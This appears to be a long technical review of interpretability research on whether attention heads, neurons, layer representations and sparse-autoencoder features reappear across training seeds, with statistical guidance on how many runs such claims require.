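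"Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads that help Pythia models tell such senses apart. They used 504 pairs of sentences for which people had rated how closely related the two uses of a word were. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the word. These distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the smallest model and about 60% for the best one.

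In the smallest model, heads 1 and 2 of layer 3 increasingly attended from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning as performance improved. Ablating them reduced performance more than ablating two other heads in the same layer did. This is evidence that the heads contribute to performance, which the study of previous-token heads lacked.

Rivière and Trott then tracked performance and attention again in all nine seeds of the smallest model, but did not repeat the ablations. Every seed improved sharply at similar checkpoints, and attention to the deciding word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Someone who ablated heads in layer 3 of a retrained copy, based on the main model, would therefore miss the most attentive head about half the time.

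A further test on the main model shows why similar attention alone is weak evidence that two heads do the same thing. Heads 1 and 2 looked alike on the original sentences, where the deciding word always comes directly before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase between the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 attended mainly to "of", so it behaved more like a previous-token head. The seed comparison used only the original sentences, so the heads it matched across seeds could be of either kind.

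### Individual neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons in GPT-2 models of the same size trained from five different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other models for the neuron whose activations over 100 million tokens correlated most strongly with its own.

With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly good even by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore mixed the neurons of each layer at random, much as the cat and car units were mixed earlier, and searched again among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is its highest correlation with a real neuron minus its highest correlation with a mixture, averaged over the other four models. For example, if those correlations average 0.8 and 0.4, the excess is 0.4. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but they don't claim a principled basis for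 that cut-off.

In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (slightly over 1%) passed, compared with about 4% in the small model. Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to a single letter of the alphabet (18 of the 26 letters had such a neuron). Others responded to a comma just before the current token, to the position in the text, or to a subject such as medicine. A neuron that had a good match in one of the other models usually had one in all of them.

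These figures come from a strict test, because each neuron needs a single counterpart. If one network used one neuron for French text and another divided the work between two, the test could find no match even though both networks handle French in much the same way. Patterns across many neurons returned more reliably. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that raise the probability of a related group of tokens became more common from about the middle layer onward. Near the final layer, neurons that lower the probability of such a group were more common.

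A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons through training in five models. They appeared early, and more than 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly raised the models' loss, so this recurring minority matters to the models' predictions. The 2026 finding that most neurons of a large Qwen model have one main role comes from a single trained model. A neuron can have a clear role in one run without having a counterpart in the next, so the finding doesn't show that the recurring minority is larger than Gurnee and colleagues thought.

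### Whole layers

Researchers can avoid matching units by comparing how two networks arrange the same inputs. Neuroscientists developed a method for this, representational similarity analysis, because they had no way to match parts of a brain with parts of a computer model. For each network, the researcher records a layer's activations for the same set of pictures and tabulates the distance between the activations for every pair of pictures. Two layers are similar if their tables agree.

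Suppose a layer with two units gives three pictures the activations (0, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 4). The distances between them are 5, 4 and 3. A layer in another network gives the same pictures the activations (0, 0), (5, 0) and (3.2, 2.4). The two tables of distances are identical because the second set of points is a rotation of the first, yet the third picture activates only one unit in the first network and both units in the second. The method is useful for comparing seeds because rotating the activations or renumbering the units doesn't change the result, but for the same reason it can't show whether any single neuron has returned.

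*Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020) compared ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were 84 to 86% accurate. For each network, the researchers measured the distance between its responses to every pair of 1,000 test pictures from ten categories, which gave 499,500 distances. They then compared two networks by squaring the correlation between their lists of distances, which gives the share of variance the lists have in common.

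The first layers were highly similar across runs, but agreement fell with depth, to 44% in the last layer. In a second architecture, agreement fell to 71%. In AlexNet, a larger classifier, agreement was lowest in one of the late layers, at 62%, and then rose again to 84%. For the first architecture, changing the seed had about as much effect as training on entirely different pictures from the same categories.

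A single figure for a layer also doesn't show where the networks disagree. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only the ten averages, agreement in the last layer was 88% instead of 44%. The networks placed cats, ships and lorries similarly relative to one another, but differed in how they arranged individual pictures within a category. Training rewards a classifier for separating the categories, but not for arranging the pictures within them in any particular way. The agreement figure also depends on how distance is measured. The 44% comes from a measure based on correlations between activations, which rotations can affect somewhat. Straight-line distance gives 74%.

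### Training settings that affect agreement

Mehrer and colleagues raised agreement between seeds from 44% to about 65% by using dropout, which switches off random units during training. Consistency across seeds therefore depends partly on how the networks are trained.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact analysis of a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx, where E and W are weight matrices. As with the cat and car units, a matching change to W can undo any invertible change to the compressed inputs, so the reconstruction error stays the same. But if the change stretches some directions more than others, it alters the distances between compressed inputs. Shi and colleagues prove that under idealised gradient descent the random starting weights determine the stretch, so more data doesn't make these distances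 agree between runs.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, determines how much the encoder stretches each direction, so only rotations can still differ between runs. Suppose the encoder multiplies one direction by 2 and the decoder multiplies it by 0.5. The squares add up to 4.25. If both multiply by 1, the reconstruction is the same but the squares add up to only 2, so the penalty favours this solution. In experiments without the penalty, none of 48 pairs of runs met the criteria for agreement at any sample size. With it, agreement was reliable from 4,096 examples upward.

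This theory only partly predicts how real networks behave. When Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 pictures, the distances in the last linear stage agreed in all 96 pairs of runs with weight decay, as predicted. But the runs in all 96 pairs without weight decay also placed the same pictures close together, which the researchers had not expected. The classifiers of Mehrer and colleagues still differed considerably even though they were trained with a small penalty of this kind.

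### Do large models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much bolder proposal that networks with different architectures, objectives and even types of data converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things; in the hypothesis, images and texts are the shadows.

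They measured agreement by comparing nearest neighbours. For each picture in a captioned set, they found the pictures that a vision model places closest to it and the captions that a language model places closest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If each list has ten entries and two match, the score for that picture is 0.2.

Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, and among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. The first reason could explain why Mehrer and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with similarity between networks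 falling as training improved accuracy. Their classifiers had only one narrow task, which many different representations could serve.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. It concerns models that learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. In an optimal model of this kind, the similarity of two observations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one caption, these frequencies are the same for pictures and captions, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues concede that this condition fails in practice, since no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", but they found that agreement was higher when captions were more detailed.

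The highest agreement between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong or weak. With 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours for each, unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) on average by chance. The observed score is well above that, but most neighbours still differ between the two models.

The main criticism comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs. Its chance score rises with the number of directions in which activations vary. If that number is effectively 200 in both models and there are 1,024 inputs, a formula in Shi and colleagues' paper gives a chance score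 of about 0.2. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, which rises with the number of pairs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer matched their texts, and recomputing the best score many times. They took a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero point τ:

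calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

The correction reduces a score of 0.5 to 0.17 when τ is 0.4 and the maximum is 1. After correction, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

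*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) disputes part of this, finding that the overlap in neighbours collapses on much larger sets of pictures. Shi and colleagues reproduced the decline. Typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. However, a larger set contains closer neighbours, so the models' neighbours have to match on finer distinctions. The overlap expected by chance also fell, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 to about 14 times chance.

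*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models share a global structure as well as neighbours, because the shortest network of links connecting all the inputs is increasingly similar across models. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this similarity is mostly the same evidence that models share neighbours.

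Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the best score over all layers turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four model families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. How the data are prepared can also change the result. In the BLOOMZ family, at a fixed layer, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when the researchers prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, but fell when they used a simpler normalisation.

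Philosophical critics accept much of the data but dispute the conclusion. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but argues that representations cannot converge to reality, because reality isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between models can't establish what the models' activations represent, and that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious.

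Retraining a model with a new seed is a much smaller change than going from pictures to text, and it reduces agreement less. Shi and colleagues compared four pairs of Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained from different seeds. The overlap in neighbours within each pair hardly changed as the evaluation set grew, even when the ten nearest neighbours were very close. The two models' representations could still differ by a rotation, so a researcher can't use this agreement to work out which neuron or direction in the second model corresponds to one in the first.

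## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders survive a new seed?

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds can learn different features, even from the same activations of the same language model. The language model can't be the cause of the difference, because its weights are the same in both cases. Neurons don't have this problem, because researchers can identify them without training a separate tool.

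### Matching the features of two SAEs

An SAE takes an activation vector h and computes

z = σ(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

The encoder (E and b) gives each feature a number in z, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder (D and c) turns z into ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column of D is one feature's direction, called its decoder vector. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z),

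where R(z) is a penalty on activity and α is its weight. In ReLU SAEs, R(z) is usually the sum of the entries of z, known as an L1 penalty. TopK SAEs don't need a penalty, because σ keeps only the k largest entries.

Features, like attention heads, are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers match them between runs by comparing their decoder vectors. They measure cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They usually count two features as the same if the similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of up to 46 degrees. Two random directions would be much further apart.

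Two rules for pairing the features are common. The best-match rule pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other SAE, even if several features share a partner. The one-to-one rule uses the pairing with the highest total similarity in which no feature appears twice. If two features of the first SAE have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the same feature of the second, and neither is similar to any other feature there, the best-match rule gives two matches and the one-to-one rule gives one.

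### Thirty per cent or seventy-five?

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only their starting weights different. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160m, shared 42%. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more seeds were added. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggested that some features would remain unmatched however many SAEs were added.

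Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Someone who trains a single SAE will therefore miss interpretable features that another seed would have found.

A larger study gave a more favourable figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. They took one SAE as the reference and counted, for each of its features i, the number Xᵢ of other SAEs that contained a match. The estimated reappearance probability is

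p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95.

A feature with matches in 76 of the 95 other SAEs has an estimate of 0.8. The mean estimate was about 0.75, but most features had estimates near 0 or 1. Roughly half were stable, meaning they returned in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth were unstable, meaning they returned in at most 5%.

The mean reappearance probability is also the share of features that have a match in an average second SAE, so it measures much the same thing as Paulo and Belrose's 30%. The matching rule accounts for part of the gap between the two figures. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied both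 rules to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits, and found that 48% of features passed the looser rule but under 2% passed the strict one. The choice between best-match and one-to-one pairing matters far less. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got almost the same set of matched features (Jaccard index 0.98).

The two studies also used different models and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and larger models, which fits the low figure for Llama. However, larger dictionaries aren't always less stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues used four times as many features, the unstable share fell from 8% to 5% in layer 7 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160m.

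The number of features active on each input, k, also affects how many features recur across seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three values of k. About 64% of features had a match in both other SAEs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Most features at k = 256 never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% had a match in both other SAEs.

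### Are TopK SAEs less consistent?

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even with similar numbers of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, where 81% of the ReLU SAE's features were stable, compared with 52% for TopK. However, the ReLU SAE accounted for only 83% of the variance in the activations, while the TopK SAE accounted for 89%.

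Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached the opposite conclusion. On Pythia-160m, TopK SAEs were among the most consistent of seven types, with a score of 0.80. The score is the average similarity after one-to-one matching, not the share of features above a threshold, so a feature with no real counterpart lowers it. Their ReLU SAEs had many features that hardly ever fired, and these contributed little to the score. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, report that Paulo and Belrose also suggested different numbers of inactive features as a partial explanation. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that made each type most consistent, so their result shows what a type can achieve with tuning, not what it does by default.

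### Which features return?

Features that return under a new seed contribute more to the SAE's reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions from it, than features that don't. Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of features to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

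The instability may arise because training rewards an SAE for accurate reconstruction, which does little to constrain features that barely affect the reconstruction. A feature that fires only on a rare kind of dangerous request would contribute almost nothing to average error, but a monitoring system might need it. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

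Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. A language model often described unstable features in terms of spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". It more often described stable features in terms of phrases and their function, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 correctly identified which group a feature belonged to from the descriptions alone in 88 of 100 cases.

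### One plane, two sets of axes

When a feature doesn't return, the second SAE may have missed something, or it may have divided up the same thing differently. Suppose that some of a network's activations vary over a plane, and that two SAEs each have three features for this plane. The features of the first SAE point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

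Those of the second point at 60, 180 and 300 degrees:

b₁ = (0.5, 0.87), b₂ = (−1, 0), b₃ = (0.5, −0.87).

| Activation | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | a₁ | b₁ + b₃ |
| (0.5, 0.87) | a₁ + a₂ | b₁ |
| (1.5, 0.87) | 2a₁ + a₂ | 2b₁ + b₃ |

Both SAEs can reconstruct every point of the plane with at most two active features. But the highest similarity between a feature of the first SAE and a feature of the second is 0.5, so none of the six features has a match.

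Which set of features is better depends on the data and the loss. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set is better. If most of them lie along a₁, a₂ and a₃, the first SAE needs only one active feature for most inputs. The L1 penalty is then lower for the first SAE, because its feature activity for (1, 0) adds up to 1, compared with 2 in the second. A TopK SAE with k = 2 has the same loss with either set. This may be one reason why ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty often agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs.

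Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 32 dimensions. They created 80 features with directions spread over the whole space and another 20 that lay in one plane, and made each input by adding eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features under nearly every seed. The 20 features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs learned a similar region for them in each run.

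They found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the main directions of one SAE's unstable features gave a good approximation of the other SAEs' unstable features. Effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors really uses. It was 59 to 65% of the space's 768 dimensions for the unstable features and about 80% for an equally large set of stable features.

The plane makes this result look stronger than it is. An effective rank of 59 to 65% corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions, and even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture, on average, 59% of a vector's squared length. Knowing that a feature lies in such a large subspace therefore narrows down its direction very little. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can produce instability, and do not claim that it explains every unstable feature.

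In a region densely packed with features, a stable feature may have a match within the 0.7 threshold by luck, even if the second SAE hasn't found the same feature. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched features fire. The median correlation between a stable feature's activations and those of its match was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The matched features therefore respond to the same tokens, although this doesn't show that they have the same effect on the model.

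Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more stable, although they had expected them to be less stable because there would be more room to rotate the axes. They measured crowding as a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. When they compared a random stable feature with a random unstable one, the stable feature was more crowded about 82% of the time. Combining crowding with five other measurements from the same SAE raised this figure to 87%, while firing frequency alone gave 61%. Researchers can thus estimate which features would return under a new seed without having to train a second SAE, though someone first has to fit the predictor on SAEs from several seeds.

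### Parts of the network, or a useful description?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features a network uses. Each SAE lacks interpretable features that others contain, which is strong evidence that the list is incomplete. The evidence is weaker against the view that some individual features are real parts of the network. About half of the features in GPT-2 reappear with almost every new seed and, in the models Lim and colleagues examined, stable features fire on the same tokens. For at least some of the other features, the subspace is a better candidate for the real unit.

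How much this matters depends on how the SAE is used. Someone who trains one SAE, keeps it fixed and shows by ablation that a feature controls a certain output doesn't need the feature to return under another seed. Someone who finds no feature for deception needs to try other seeds before concluding that the model doesn't represent deception, since the feature may be missing only from that SAE. Song and colleagues also point out that if features don't return, researchers have to interpret them again for each new SAE.

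A function might also recur across seeds even if no individual feature does. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report such a case in small networks trained to solve equations from physics. They trained three networks for each of six equations and three SAEs for each network. The SAEs of a single network agreed very little. After matching, the average similarity was about 0.35, and only 1 to 2% of features scored above 0.7. The researchers then removed the contribution of the feature that best tracked a physical quantity, such as the steepness of the temperature curve, and measured where the network's solution changed. For the heat equation, 80% of the change fell within about 17% of the domain. When they instead removed a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations vary most, the same share of the change was spread over 70% of the domain.

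Patil and colleagues describe this localisation as stable and conclude that it is a property of the network, regardless of which SAE is used. Their experiment only partly supports this. They compared networks trained from different seeds, using one SAE for each network, so they didn't test whether a second SAE of the same network would give equally localised effects. Repeating the ablations with all three SAEs of each network would test this directly. They also state that the results varied by less than 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the spreads in their table, which appear to combine seeds and physical quantities, range from 0.11 to 0.33. Finally, they contradict themselves about which sign counts as a success when comparing the chosen features with control features.

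### Making SAEs agree

In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell early in training but then levelled off, and it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Jedryszek and Crook penalized the squared weights of the encoders and decoders in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m, using a penalty like the one that made linear autoencoders agree more. Under the strict matching rule, the shared fraction of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%. Among features with a valid description, steering the model with a feature's direction succeeded in 13% of trials, up from 6%.

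But the penalty also killed about 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at the setting used for steering. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train a small SAE without the penalty to test this. Their baseline was also unusually low. Fewer than 10% of features in their ordinary SAEs passed even the looser rule, while Lim and colleagues found 64% in the same layer of the same model, with a dictionary half the size.

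*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes requiring each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real data points, or of points that summarise them, so that it stays out of regions with no data. SAEs of this kind appeared to be much more consistent across runs. Brzozowski and Chung found that this was because the runs had all started from the same dictionary, computed by clustering the data.

With random starting dictionaries, the constraint made agreement worse. On Pythia-160m, after 50 million tokens, the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a feature and its nearest counterpart had fallen to 0.35 for constrained SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Ordinary SAEs that started from the shared clusters also agreed more than the constrained ones. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilisation (runs that start far apart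 moving closer together). Only stabilisation shows that the data determine the result. They tested one layer of one language model and a single class of images, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

They also found a flaw in how researchers measure similarity. Activations often have a large average component, and decoder vectors that share it look similar whatever they represent, because they all point in roughly the same direction from the origin. Subtracting the average reduced the mean similarity between two cluster centres from 0.36 to about zero.

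Gerasimov and colleagues took a third approach and pooled the features of several SAEs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often across them and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and its features were slightly easier to describe. They needed only a modest number of source SAEs. However, some features became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

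### Is a consistent SAE more likely to be right?

Low agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are wrong. Song and colleagues created artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with room for 160. The SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but their agreement with each other was only 0.77. Because of the spare capacity, several learned features could fit the same true one, and different runs learned different versions.

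High agreement between runs doesn't prove that the features are right either, since runs can agree because they started from the same dictionary. Agreement is better evidence when the starting dictionaries are very different. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though automated interpretability scores could still be high.

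Proving that an SAE will recover the true features requires assumptions about the data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes, among other things, that a feature is strong enough on average when it is present, because a weaker one may be impossible to isolate. Accurate reconstruction alone does not guarantee that the SAE has found the true features, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points out.

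Even two SAEs with identical dictionaries could disagree about which features are active. If the dictionary contained all six directions from the plane example, one SAE could reconstruct the activation (1, 0) perfectly from a₁ alone, and the other could do so from b₁ and b₃ together. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen at any required level of reconstruction accuracy. They also measured how much the active features overlap in TopK SAEs on Pythia-160m. The matched decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of features active on the same input had a Jaccard index of only 0.40. Each SAE had 40 active features per input, so two SAEs typically had about 23 in common.

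Nelson and colleagues show that both the dictionary and the active features are nearly unique if reconstruction is accurate, features that might be confused are close to perpendicular, and features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In practice, a simpler change produced the largest gain on Pythia. Allowing features to take negative values raised the Jaccard index to 0.63 but made reconstruction slightly worse. For someone who uses features to flag inputs, this index matters more than the similarity of the dictionaries, because a flag depends on whether the feature fires.

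## How many training runs are needed, and what can they not show?

Researchers train only a small sample of the runs that the same recipe (the data, architecture, objective and optimiser) could produce. Seed consistency is therefore an estimate, and a property that appears in every one of a few runs could still be missing from many other possible runs.

### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a property appears in a share p of all possible runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it appears in every one of n runs is pⁿ. To find a lower bound on p, we discard every value that would make a perfect record happen less than 5% of the time. The smallest value left satisfies

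pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all with the property | 95% lower bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.89 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

Trott found heads that attend to the previous token in all nine seeds at each model size, but such heads could still be absent from more than a quarter of runs. A single exception reduces the lower bound on the success rate from 0.74 for ten successes in ten runs to 0.61 for nine in ten.

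This is the one-sided form of a standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to the rate of harmful outputs. The more familiar error bar uses the standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, point out that the standard error is zero when every trial succeeds, so three successes in three runs would look like certainty. They consider Clopper-Pearson somewhat too cautious and recommend alternatives, including a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all values of p as equally likely. When all n runs succeed, the Bayesian lower bound is 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for n + 1 successful runs. With five runs, the bound is 0.61 instead of 0.55, so the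 choice of method makes little difference.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a success before they look at the new runs. The run in which they discovered the property shouldn't count as a trial, because they chose to study the property after seeing it there. One original model and four retrained copies therefore give four trials, with a bound of 0.47.

### Runs that are less independent than they look

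The formula assumes that the random choices in each run are independent of those in the others. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, three runs with different seeds had different starting weights but used the training data in the same order, because the training software set the order with a separate random-number generator. A property that depended on that order would have appeared in all three runs.

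Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower task, can also inflate the count of independent runs. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT from scratch with 25 seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times per task. If a property appeared in all 125 fine-tuned models for a task, the lower bound on the share of pre-training runs with the property would be 0.89, because only 25 pre-training runs were independent. Using n = 125 in the formula would wrongly give 0.98.

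Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap estimates how much an average score could vary with the choice of seeds and test examples by resampling both. It doesn't help with a perfect record, since any resample of 25 successes also contains 25 successes.

### When the average describes no run

An average over seeds can be misleading if the runs fall into separate groups. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, one group of runs solved most of the 40-digit sums and another failed at nearly all of them. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose much more gradually, and the accuracy of those runs mostly did too.

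Suppose for simplicity that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, and that the share of successful runs is 40% at one model size and 60% at the next. The mean score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 36% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden new ability. They also have a 16% chance of seeing the reverse, which looks like a collapse.

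Zhao and colleagues found clusters in three other tasks as well.

| Task | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting over sequences twice as long as in training | 250 per model size | As width grows, the mean falls and then rises, but successful runs keep improving |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80 per data mixture | When MMLU questions make up 10% of the training data, one group scores near 0% and another 25% or more |
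| Turning statements into questions | 80 per setting | With three layers, runs cluster around 70%; with six, most score 100% and some 0% |

The MMLU result partly reflects whether a model answers in the right format. Guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores near 0% hasn't learned to answer with one of the options. To avoid the cost of training from scratch, the researchers reset the final attention layer and the output layer of a pretrained model and continued training.

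When Zhao and colleagues measured the largest prediction error on any token of an addition answer, which changes smoothly, the runs still formed two groups. The clusters therefore don't come only from scoring answers as right or wrong. The ordinary training loss of 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster, so researchers can't tell from a normal training loss which group a run belongs to.

Internal properties can have the same pattern. Trott compares this to the previous-token heads in the smallest Pythia model, which are in layer 3 or 4 depending on the seed, so an average layer of 3.5 would describe none of them.

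A small sample can also miss a group of runs entirely. If a share q of runs belongs to the group, the chance of seeing none of them in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 10% of runs, ten runs miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring that below 5%. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports two outliers in a set of 50 Pythia runs, both among the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model. It defines outliers as runs whose accuracy is more than two standard deviations from the average. A few runs could meet that definition by chance, but only these two had sudden spikes in their training loss, which is stronger evidence that they differ from the rest. Someone who had trained three of the ten would have had a 47% chance of missing both.

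### Shared shortcuts

Even hundreds of runs can agree for a reason that fails on new inputs. Suppose every cow in a set of training pictures stands on grass. A classifier can do well by detecting grass, and since all the runs learn from the same pictures, they may all do so. If 59 out of 59 runs have a direction that responds to these pictures of cows, at least 95% of runs of this recipe probably have one, but it may not respond to a cow on a beach. More seeds improve the estimate but don't test what happens when the pictures change. Runs that agree on familiar inputs can also differ from each other on new ones.

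Models from different developers share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

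*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two unrelated forecasters who both answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The measure based on wrong answers doesn't have this problem.

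### How much early accidents matter

Path dependence is the degree to which small events during training, especially early ones, determine the finished network. A new seed may well change a property that is highly path dependent, but when path dependence is low, runs reach the same result by different routes.

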